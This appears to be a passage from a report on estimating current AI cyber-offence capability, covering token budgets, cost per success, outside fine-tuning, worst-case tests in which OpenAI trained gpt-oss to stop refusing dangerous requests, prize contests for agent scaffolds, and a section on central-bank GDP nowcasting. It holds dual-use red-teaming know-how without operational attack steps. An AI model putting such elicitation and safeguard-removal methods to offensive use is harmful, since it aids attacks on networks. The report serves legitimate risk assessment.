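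Here *N* is the number of attempts, *s*ᵢ is the final score of attempt *i* (1 if the task was solved, 0 if not), and *κ*ᵢ is the number of tokens the agent had used when it reached that score. The indicator **1** equals one if the solution came within *t* tokens and zero otherwise. One set of long runs also gives the score at every smaller budget. If *S*(*t*) is still rising at the largest budget, its value there is only a lower bound on the score the agent could reach with more tokens.

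AISI estimated time horizons at different token budgets from success rates that were censored, meaning that runs stopped at the budget even if the agent had not solved the task. An agent that reaches 2.5 million tokens without a solution might have solved the task with more tokens, or might never have solved it. For the best models, the estimated 80% horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. For another recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

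One can compare the sevenfold rise with progress between models, although AISI does not make this calculation itself. Seven is 2.8 doublings, and at 4.7 months per doubling

$$\log_2 7 \times 4.7 \approx 13 \text{ months}$$

The larger budget thus raised the estimate by about as much as 13 months of new models had under the old limit. The 13-month figure is rough, because the newest models had already beaten the 4.7-month trend, and at a faster pace the same rise would equal fewer months.

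The 14-hour estimate is also uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, 14 hours is longer than any task it tested. AISI's fitting method also included a standard penalty that keeps estimates from becoming extreme when a model succeeds at nearly everything. The estimate therefore depends partly on this penalty, which may also explain how AISI produced an estimate when it had earlier thought that impossible.

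The 2-hour estimate could be too low. METR (2026) points out in a July note on measuring ability that the early part of a long run is comparable to a short run only if the agent does not plan around its limit. An agent that knew it had 2.5 million tokens might work faster and check less.

Progress also appears faster at larger budgets. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues attributed the difference between generations mainly to newer models solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less to their using fewer tokens. A correction for budget measured on last year's model would therefore tend to be too small for this year's.

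### Why a limit cuts off the longest tasks first

An agent working on a long job has more files to read, more commands to run and more mistakes to repair. AISI took 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks and, for each, found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The results roughly followed a power law:

$$\text{tokens needed} \propto (\text{human time})^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0$$

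With these exponents, a task that takes a person twice as long needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Because the pattern holds for the successful attempts that used the fewest tokens, AISI attributes it to the work itself and not just to wasted effort. When every task has the same token limit, models can make a full attempt at short tasks but run out of tokens on long ones. No model succeeded at The Last Ones, a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

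Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that we should expect a roughly linear link between time horizon and compute because larger tasks take more tokens. This helps in interpreting the capped score, since some of the gain from a larger budget comes from letting the agent finish the task rather than from better use of the tokens.

The power law is a poor guide to the budget for a particular task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found only a modest link between experts' difficulty ratings and token use, and reports that 11.1% of tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. These results are compatible with the power law, since AISI's tasks cover a much wider range of lengths and AISI counted only the success that used the fewest tokens. AISI's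 rounded examples are steeper than its fitted law. AISI puts an hour-long task at millions of tokens and a week's work at billions, but with an exponent of 1, a 40-hour week would need only 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

If tokens were the only obstacle, the same law implies that a budget 20 times larger would let agents do tasks 20 to 70 times longer, but the measured horizon grew only sevenfold. Some of the shortfall may come from the lack of long tasks in the suite, but agents also fail for reasons that more tokens don't fix.

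Time limits have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, ended because time ran out. At the default time limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher with the Codex scaffold than with the Terminus-2 scaffold, but a longer limit removed most of the gap. A scaffold may therefore score higher partly because it is faster, so corrections for scaffold and budget can overlap.

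### Estimating the score at an untested budget

In the March study, success rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates the possible stakes with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or 4.64 doublings, and the gain per doubling is

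$$b = \frac{30 - 5}{\log_2(50/2)} = \frac{25}{4.64} \approx 5.4 \text{ points}$$

The estimate for 10 million tokens is then

$$5 + 5.4 \times \log_2(10/2) \approx 17.5\%$$

This is exactly halfway between the two known scores, because 10 million is five times 2 million and a fifth of 50 million.

The line is less reliable outside the measured range. At 1 million tokens it gives a success rate slightly below zero. At 1 billion it gives 53%, but the two original scores are not enough to show whether the curve flattens before then. Budgets that large are now realistic. AISI cites a recent model that used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks.

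The straight line probably reflects the test suite as well as the model. AISI suggests that each larger budget lets the model complete another group of tasks. If the tasks' token requirements are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget will add a similar number of tasks. With the same model, a suite of many short tasks and few long ones would produce a curve that rises early and then flattens. So the 5.4-point figure cannot be applied to another benchmark. AISI lists predicting high-budget scores from lower-budget runs as an open problem. Until there is a tested method, interpolating between two measured budgets is reasonable, but extrapolating more than a doubling or two past the larger one is a guess.

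### Where extra tokens stop helping

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with compute budgets well above the usual range. The gains below are averages across the models, measured from the top of that range.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
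| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely, with margins of about 10 and 11 points, and the FrontierMath sample had only twelve problems. The gains on the software benchmarks were small partly because the starting budgets were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 to 10 million tokens raised software performance by about 25%, so most of the benefit comes before the budgets at the top of the usual range. AISI also took METR's results to suggest that success might not keep rising with budget on all software tasks. This fits METR's finding that quadrupling Claude Code's tokens barely changed its time horizon.

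On HealthBench, every model's score stopped rising within the usual budget, even though the raised limit was more than 600 times larger. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak. When McFadyen and colleagues varied the feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points if the agent learned whether each answer was right and 8.3 if it did not. Someone attacking a computer usually finds out whether an attempt worked, while someone asking for medical advice may not find out for weeks, so a slope measured on hacking tasks would probably overstate how much extra compute helps in medicine.

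A plateau can also depend on how the agent spends its tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same HealthBench budget into ten separate attempts and counted only the best, the share of cases that passed a fixed quality mark rose from 50% to 78%. A user would still need a way to pick the best attempt. On SWE-Bench Pro without feedback, about 92% of unsolved attempts ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, even though it had tokens left. A scaffold that pushed it to try something different might have moved the plateau.

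Readers often can't tell whether a published score comes from the rising or the flat part of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources, including research papers, company reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state a token budget.

### The price of a success

Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. For independent attempts with an average cost *C* and a probability of success *p*, it is *C*/*p*. At $10 an attempt and a 30% success rate, a success costs about $33.

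AISI found that on difficult tasks, the cost per success fell and then rose as the budget grew. Very short runs seldom succeed, and very long ones waste money on attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That point helps estimate what a poorly funded attacker can afford, but it can miss what a well-funded one can achieve. In the 5% and 30% illustration, if every attempt used its full budget, a success would take 40 million tokens with the short runs and 167 million with the long ones. But on a task that needs 30 million tokens, the short runs would fail however often someone repeated them.

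An actor's limit is usually money, so a fall in the price of tokens has the same effect as a larger budget. If the price fell to a quarter, the same spending would buy four times as many tokens, and those two doublings would add about 11 points in the illustration. The actor could do more with the same model, without a new scaffold, prompt or technique.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that inference prices fall by a median of 50-fold per year, with a range from 9 to 900. He calculates that the cost of running one widely used set of benchmarks fell 73-fold per year, or 27-fold with a different way of averaging that leaves out an outlier. But he tracked the cheapest model that reached a given score, which is often a new model. A nowcast of one existing model needs that model's own price history, and its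 price may fall much more slowly. Ruiloba Portilla also found that scores on public benchmarks levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period he studied, so cheaper tokens eventually stop adding ability.

AISI's most recent result, published on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), comes from a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

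GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, so the 50-million limit from March would have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures support the view that the model itself is the main constraint, at least at the budgets AISI gave Sol.

The $168 price applies to unusual conditions. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the result applies to someone who has bypassed them, not to an ordinary customer. Zorz reports that the network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff or incident response, and that AISI disabled some Windows security features for technical reasons. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could have improved the results. However, a configuration error gave the models a better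 starting position than AISI intended, so breaking into the network as designed may cost more than $168.

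## Fine-tuning and small-budget improvement by outside users

AISI spent its extra money on running an agent for longer, without otherwise changing it. Outsiders can also spend money on improving the agent itself, by rewriting its instructions, redesigning its scaffold or training the model further. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much such changes add when the computing budget is the equivalent of eight hours on one H100, a data-centre AI chip. They put the price at under $36.

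### Eight hours on one chip

The Princeton-led team took its tasks from InterCode CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles from a security competition for high-school students. In each puzzle, the player looks for a flag, a hidden string of characters that proves the puzzle is solved. The team dropped ten unsolvable puzzles and split the rest into a development set of 54 for practice and a test set of 36, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

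The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model that anyone can download. It got no help from people, stronger models or the web. It could learn only from its own attempts and from whether the flag was correct, so any improvement came from the model and the compute.

Wei and colleagues tried five changes. Three used compute while the agent worked on a puzzle. It could start again from scratch, take more steps before stopping, or read through its last failed attempt and rewrite its instructions. The other two used compute beforehand, on the development set. The model could train on its own correct solutions, or propose new scaffolds and keep whichever scored best.

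The team fine-tuned the model on only 33 examples, which were its successful attempts from one run through the development puzzles. After five passes over these examples, the model did better on unseen test puzzles, however many attempts it was allowed. Ten passes were too many because the model's attempts became more alike, so it gained less from repeated attempts.

Before any changes, the agent solved 58% of the test puzzles with one attempt at each. The most effective change, rewriting the instructions between attempts, raised the score by more than 40% relative to that baseline, to at least 81%. But the higher score counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the baseline allows only one. If every puzzle were equally hard, two independent attempts would be enough to produce the same gain:

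$$1-(1-0.58)^2 \approx 0.82$$

Real puzzles vary, and extra attempts don't help with those the agent can never solve, so repetition alone would raise the score more slowly than this. Rewriting the instructions worked better than plain repetition. Still, much of the 40% comes from extra attempts, and less than half comes from fine-tuning.

An attacker can't always use extra attempts. Someone with a copy of a program can retry as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. If only one attempt counts, the attacker has to improve the agent in advance, which takes more compute because they have to collect practice tasks and test many versions. Wei and colleagues therefore want separate risk assessments for the two situations.

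The model dates from 2024, so the 40% is not a reliable estimate for current models, but testers can still use the method on them. A tester fixes a budget, separates practice tasks from test tasks, changes whatever an attacker could change, and reports the best score for each amount of the budget used. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites the 40% as evidence that static audits underestimate risk, but does not repeat the experiment on a newer model.

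*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an AI agent can train a base model to do well on a given test, using one H100, ten hours and internet access, but no starter code or training data. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports overall PostTrainBench scores of 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.5% for Grok 4.5. These scores measure the trained models' final performance, so they don't show how much each one improved. Base models also have more room for improvement than finished products because they have had only their main training. For a nowcast, the benchmark is mainly evidence that outsiders now need less expertise to fine-tune a model, because an AI agent can attempt the whole job for them.

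### Why checkable work improves fastest

AISI thinks larger budgets help most where an agent can check its own work. Such checks also make training cheap, because a program can pick the successful attempts out of thousands, without human help, to use as training data. Wei and colleagues add that the money at stake in hacking justifies large spending.

Defenders use the same technique. *Minerva* (2026) describes training models to analyse cyber threats by having a program compare each answer with the known correct one, without human ratings. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes applying reinforcement learning to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, after fine-tuning it on worked examples. The reinforcement learning added between 5.8 and 9.7 points on three tests of security analysis, while the score on a test of security knowledge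 fell by 2.4 points. This training seems to improve how a model works through a problem more than what it knows.

Extra effort can quickly stop helping on tasks that have no flag to find. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that agents solved more offensive security puzzles with larger budgets, but that the strongest models came close to their best score on defensive investigations within about 20 tool calls.

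A striking recent gain came from a developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, rather than from outside users. Z.ai writes in its model card for *GLM-5.3* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training. The score on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4, and the score on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 3.0 rose from 4.6 to 28.3. Z.ai writes that cyber ability grew faster than the company expected, although Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that it had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments.

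The releases, in June and August, were only about two months apart. Few outsiders could match a developer's training run, so these gains are a poor estimate of what a typical user can add. But they show that a strong 2026 model can still improve a lot with further training, especially on tasks that can be checked automatically. A nowcast should allow for larger later gains on such tasks than on work that only an expert can judge.

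### Open and closed models

Outside users access a closed model through the developer's interface. They can change the instructions, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The developer keeps the weights, so it can monitor requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that developers permanently lose these options when they publish the weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run the model on a private machine.

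*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, divides the people who might misuse an open-weight model into four groups. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and do not change the weights. Skilled developers fine-tune cheaply on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and compute comparable to those of the model's developer.

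A professional team can also publish its modified model for ordinary users to download. An ordinary user may therefore become much more capable in a day, without learning or spending anything. A nowcast for that user has to track what better-equipped groups release.

A model's size gives some protection against small-budget fine-tuning. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, against 32 billion for the model in the Princeton experiment. At one byte per weight, it takes up 753 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so just loading the model would take ten chips, which would use up the budget of eight chip-hours in 48 minutes. Training takes still more memory. But outside users can still change instructions and scaffolds cheaply, because hosting companies sell access to open-weight models by the token.

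The developer of an open-weight model sees very little of how outside users fine-tune or otherwise improve it. The hosting page for *GLM-5.3* lists about 410,000 downloads in a month but only 3 public fine-tunes and 37 compressed copies, and it doesn't show what people have done in private. The developer of a closed model can see some of what users do in its usage logs.

Where direct evidence is missing, an estimate can start from how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index. So what the best closed models could do half a year ago is a rough guide to what people can do today without safeguards. This guide probably underestimates a little, because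 AISI did not try any special elicitation on the open models.

### Looking for the worst case before release

A developer can't recall published weights, so it has a strong reason to test before release how much outsiders could improve the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They simulated an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning system to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity.

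Scores on many biology tests rose substantially after fine-tuning, partly because the model stopped refusing to answer. The released model scores zero on one test only because it refuses. Access to a web browser also helped. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Of OpenAI's internal biology tests, it beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, on only one, by one point.

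For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 CTF puzzles and kept the professional-level ones for the test. The score rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. On simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or abandoned promising approaches, and had little to do with security knowledge.

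A budget of a million dollars or more bought almost no improvement in the field where the Princeton team had gained 40% for $36. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Wallace and colleagues scored the professional puzzles on whether any of 12 attempts succeeded, so their baseline already included the benefit of repeated attempts. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent before release, which left less for further training to add. A nowcaster should therefore check how a developer scored and trained its model before adding an allowance for outside improvement.

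OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the relevant capability threshold in its safety policy, and the comparison contributed to its decision to publish gpt-oss. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also reviewed the tests.

METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the six that METR considered most urgent. METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't tell how far below them the model scored. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and could recommend only what OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources. The test would not cover a model that a biology start-up had heavily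 retrained for its own research and then published.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed the maximum, because they had little training data, used simple scaffolds and did not repeat any of the main training with the dangerous material put back. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case fine-tuning tests necessary before an open-weight release, and write that such tests give tighter upper bounds than ordinary evaluations. "Upper bound" is too strong for the OpenAI result, because one team's failure to raise a score shows only what that team could achieve with 2025 methods, and later attackers will have better ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. A worst-case fine-tuning test is still much more informative than a score for the unmodified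 model, which is all that the *GLM-5.3* model card provides.

### Contests with prizes

A developer's team can only try the methods it thinks of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used scaffolds to get more cyber ability out of some models than testers had measured before release. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) gives two examples. On one of Meta's tests of memory errors, simple changes to the agent raised the success rate from 5% to 100%. On InterCode CTF, where published success rates had reached 40%, another team got 92% from GPT-4o after five weeks of work.

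Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a 48-hour contest in March 2025 to see whether a prize would bring out such improvements sooner. It had 20 puzzles, a prize pool of $7,500 and 403 registered teams, nearly all of them human. They had set the difficulty so that their own agent would solve about half the puzzles, but it solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19.

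The top four agents took very different amounts of work. The makers of one, CAI, spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, while a participant working alone spent 17 hours on another. A third was Palisade's own adaptation of Claude Code. With only 20 puzzles, the contest was too easy to show whether the extra work on CAI had made it better.

The agents' scores diverged in a larger contest later that month, Cyber Apocalypse, which had 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. CAI solved 20 challenges and finished in roughly the top tenth, while Palisade's three agents solved 5, 3 and 2. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. If Palisade had tested alone, this gap in its tools would have led it to report only a quarter of what an AI agent could do. People who build their tools separately are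 less likely to share a gap, which is the main advantage of a contest over an in-house test.

Recruitment was harder than the organisers expected. They invited nine start-ups that build offensive AI tools, and none took part. CAI's makers, who got the best result in both contests, had approached Palisade themselves. The prize was also small for the work involved, since the whole $7,500 would have paid only $15 an hour for CAI's 500 hours. Companies with valuable methods may prefer to keep them secret, and criminals will, so a contest score indicates only a lower bound on what AI can do.

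The contests also measured the best combination of model and scaffold that anyone entered. To estimate what a particular model can currently do, an organiser would have to require every team to use it, cap spending and write new puzzles. Repeating the contest every few months under the same rules would show how much outsiders had learned to get from that model since its release.

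## How central banks estimate current GDP

Central banks have been estimating the present from late and partial data for much longer than AI evaluators have. They estimate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces, and can eventually check their estimates against an official figure. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, followed by two fuller estimates over the next two months. Officials who set interest rates in the middle of a quarter must therefore wait more than two months for even a rough official figure for that quarter.

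Other data arrive sooner, but on staggered dates. Business surveys usually describe the month in which they appear, while industrial production figures describe the month before. Agencies later revise many of these numbers, and the BEA revises GDP too. US growth rates are annualised, meaning they show how much the economy would grow in a year at the quarter's pace. In late October 2026 the BEA put third-quarter growth at 3.4%, and on 25 November it raised the figure to 4.3% (Chinn, *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, 2026). The final third-quarter estimate from GDPNow, a running estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, was 3.3% (EconoTimes, *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth*, 2026). That was 0.1 percentage points below the BEA's first figure and 1.0 below the revised one.

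### Two hundred series and two factors

Forecasters used to combine judgement with "bridge equations", small regressions that link a few monthly series to quarterly GDP. *Nowcasting* (Giannone, Reichlin and Small, 2007) set out a way to use about 200 series at once. Its data began in 1982 and covered only about 90 quarters of GDP growth, too few for an ordinary regression to estimate a separate weight for each series.

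They got round this by using the fact that economic series tend to rise and fall together. When business is good, firms hire more people, order more steel and give cheerful answers to surveys. The model attributes this shared movement to a few common factors, which are latent variables: nobody observes them directly, so the model has to infer them from the series. Giannone and colleagues used two factors and wrote the model in state-space form, as a pair of equations:

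$$x_t = \mu + \Lambda F_t + \xi_t$$

$$F_t = A F_{t-1} + B u_t$$

In the upper equation, *x*ₜ is the list of indicators for month *t*, *μ* holds their averages and *F*ₜ holds the two factors. The matrix *Λ* sets how strongly each series responds to each factor. The term *ξ*ₜ contains whatever is specific to one series, such as the effect of a strike on car production. The lower equation describes how the factors change over time. Part of last month's value carries over through *A*, and new shocks *u*ₜ enter through *B*. A further regression converts the estimated factors into GDP growth.

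Giannone and colleagues first cut every series off at the last month for which all of them had data. They extracted principal components from this complete table, which are weighted averages of the series that capture as much of the shared movement as possible, and used them to fit the equations. They then put the recent, incomplete months back and estimated the factors with the Kalman smoother. The smoother extends the Kalman filter, which works through data in time order and revises its estimate of the factors at each step. The smoother also uses later data to improve the estimates for earlier months.

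### One step of the Kalman filter

Suppose that there is only one latent variable, the current growth rate. Before the next release the model's estimate is 2.0%, with a variance of 1.0. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the estimate is typically off by about one point. A business survey then comes out that points to growth of 3.0%. Past surveys of this kind have been noisy, with an error variance of 3.0. The filter gives the survey a weight equal to the estimate's share of the total variance:

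$$K = \frac{1.0}{1.0 + 3.0} = 0.25$$

The estimate moves a quarter of the way towards the survey, and its variance falls by a quarter:

$$2.0 + 0.25 \times (3.0 - 2.0) = 2.25\%, \qquad (1 - 0.25) \times 1.0 = 0.75$$

If the survey had been more reliable, with an error variance of one third, its weight would have been 0.75 and the new estimate 2.75%. With several factors, matrices replace the single numbers, but the method is the same.

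A second survey with the same reading and the same noise would get a weight of 0.75/3.75, or 0.2. It would raise the estimate to 2.4% and cut the variance to 0.6. These figures are correct only if the errors in the two surveys are independent. If both surveys cover the same firms, the second mostly repeats the errors of the first, and the calculated variance is too small. Giannone and colleagues assume independence in their equations. They argue that mild violations do little harm when there are many series, because errors peculiar to one series tend to average out.

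Uncertainty also grows between releases because the economy keeps changing. If a month of new shocks adds 0.25 to the variance, the 0.75 left after the first survey rises back to 1.0 by the next month's survey. With one such survey a month, the variance would keep moving between 0.75 and 1.0, however many years of surveys the model had.

### News, missing data and quarterly figures

Economists call the difference between a release and the model's prediction for it "news". In the example, the model predicted that the survey would point to 2.0%, so the news was one point. A reading of exactly 2.0% would have left the estimate unchanged but still reduced the variance. A strong number can lower a nowcast if the model predicted a stronger one. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's nowcast fell by 0.6 points in the week to 7 July 2023, which Liberty Street Economics, the bank's blog, attributes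 to worse-than-expected manufacturing surveys and trade data.

A published nowcast moves in response to news, but also when agencies revise old data and when the bank periodically re-estimates the model's equations. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) attributes 9.4% of the nowcast's movement in 2017–2019 to data revisions and another 6.3% to re-estimation.

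Only the unexpected part of a release changes the nowcast, so the value of a series depends on when it is published. If two series were identical, the later one would add nothing. Industrial production is close to what GDP measures, yet Giannone and colleagues found that it did not reduce the nowcast's uncertainty, because earlier releases had already conveyed most of the information. The block of releases with the largest effect included the Philadelphia Fed's business survey, which is the first release each month to describe the current month.

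On any given day, some series run up to the current month and others stop a month or two earlier. Giannone and colleagues call this the "jagged edge" of the data. Their model treats a missing figure as one with infinite noise. In the example, the weight would be 1.0/(1.0 + ∞), which is zero, so the estimate would stay at 2.0% with a variance of 1.0. Forecasters therefore don't have to guess the missing figure or discard the series that have already arrived.

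The method can't replace missing information, though. Most official releases stopped during the US government shutdown of October 2025. The Atlanta Fed's *Current and Past GDPNow Commentaries* (2026) records that the bank based its 7 October update on a single private survey and left its estimate at 3.8%. The BEA did not publish its first third-quarter figure until 23 December. A steady nowcast in those weeks mostly reflected the shortage of new data.

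Quarterly figures need one more step. Almuzara and colleagues treat the growth of a quarterly series as a weighted average of unobserved monthly growth rates. For the first quarter of a year the formula is

$$Y_{Q1} = \tfrac{1}{9}\left(y_{\text{Mar}} + 2y_{\text{Feb}} + 3y_{\text{Jan}} + 2y_{\text{Dec}} + y_{\text{Nov}}\right)$$

January counts most because growth that month raises output in all three months of the new quarter and none of the old one, while growth in March raises output only in March. November and December also count because quarterly growth compares the average of one quarter with the average of the quarter before. With this formula, the filter can use monthly employment figures and quarterly GDP in the same model.

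### Testing with the data of the time

A nowcast will look more accurate than it is if testers use today's revised figures to predict a quarter from ten years ago. A fair backtest gives the model only the data forecasters had on each date, including numbers that agencies later corrected. Economists call the data available on a given date a vintage.

Giannone and colleagues could not find past versions of all their data series, so they ran what they called a "pseudo" real-time test. For each month from 1995 to 2004, they hid the figures that agencies would not yet have published. The remaining figures came from a data set collected in March 2005 and included later revisions. A partial check using GDP as first published gave similar results.

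In the first month of a quarter, the model's estimate of that quarter's growth was less accurate than an assumption of constant growth. It became more accurate at the start of the second month, when the employment report came out. For later quarters, neither the model nor a survey of professional forecasters was more accurate than the constant-growth assumption.

Almuzara and colleagues went further and used real vintages from 2006 onwards, re-estimating the model every quarter and updating the nowcast every Friday. But they designed the model in 2023, already knowing about the pandemic. One of its factors is active only from March to September 2020, and nobody could have chosen those dates in advance. They call the results "historical reconstructions" for this reason. Nowcasts that a bank published at the time are better evidence. The New York Fed stops updating each nowcast when the first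 official figure comes out and keeps it in a public archive, as *Just Released* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) explains.

### The New York and Atlanta models

The New York Fed launched its Staff Nowcast in 2016. The current version is based directly on the model that Giannone and colleagues built, and it uses 35 series and five factors. Every series responds to a global factor. Surveys, prices and labour-market data each have their own factor as well, and the fifth factor is for the pandemic. A slowly changing trend captures the long decline in average US growth.

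GDPNow, which the Atlanta Fed put online in 2014, copies the BEA's method for calculating GDP. The BEA adds up consumer spending, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. GDPNow forecasts 13 components of this sum separately and combines them. Bridge equations connect each component to the monthly data that the BEA will use for it, and a factor model fills in the months still missing. According to slides from a webinar, TABE's *The Atlanta Feds GDPNow model during the pandemic* (2021), the model also makes a second forecast of each component from past quarterly figures alone. It averages the two forecasts, weighting them by their past accuracy and giving the monthly data more weight as more arrive.

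The banks also estimate different quantities. GDPNow estimates the BEA's first published figure. A New York Fed economist told Liberty Street Economics in 2017 that the Staff Nowcast is meant to measure economic activity in real time rather than match any one GDP release.

Almuzara and colleagues report mean squared errors, while the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow* (2026) page reports root mean squared errors, so the table uses root mean squared errors for both. They are in percentage points and cover each model's last nowcast before the BEA's first estimate.

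| Model | Quarters | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| New York, reconstructed | 2006 Q2 to 2019 Q4 | 1.1 |
| New York, reconstructed | 2020 Q4 to 2023 Q1 | 2.8 |
| New York, reconstructed | 2006 Q2 to 2023 Q1, without 2020 Q2 and Q3 | 1.6 |
| Atlanta | 2011 Q3 to 2025 Q2 | 1.2 |

The table can't show which model is better, because New York's errors come from a reconstruction and leave out the two most volatile quarters of the pandemic, while Atlanta's come mostly from published nowcasts and include them. Both models' errors grew after 2019. GDPNow's average error, ignoring sign, was about 0.5 points in the five and a half years before the pandemic and 1.9 points from then until early 2022, according to the Atlanta Fed (2022). Forecasters surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* had the same average error before the pandemic and a slightly smaller one afterwards, at 1.7 points. The Atlanta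 Fed sees no compelling evidence that GDPNow is more accurate than professional forecasters.

Two sensible models can give very different estimates for the same quarter. For the first quarter of 2022, GDPNow estimated growth of 0.4%, while the reconstructed New York model gives 4.1%. The BEA first reported that the economy shrank by 1.4%. The New York model's 5.5-point error that quarter accounts for about two fifths of its total squared error over the ten quarters after the worst of the pandemic.

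In normal times, both models improve as data accumulate. Before the pandemic, the New York model's root-mean-square error fell from 1.5 points two months before the official release to 1.1 on the day before. After the pandemic, the error was 2.5 points one month before the release and 2.8 on the last day. Extra data evidently did not help much in the post-pandemic period, though it covers only ten quarters, too few to support a firm conclusion.

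GDPNow's record since mid-2025 has also been mixed. Its final errors in the next three quarters were 0.8, 1.6 and 0.8 points.

### How the pandemic broke the New York model

A model like the New York Fed's uses past data to estimate how large a normal surprise is. In spring 2020, US payrolls fell by 20.2 million in one month, a far larger drop than any in the model's data. The bank kept publishing its nowcast for more than a year, then suspended it in September 2021. McGeever, a Reuters columnist, quotes the bank's explanation that uncertainty and volatile data had "posed a number of challenges" to the model.

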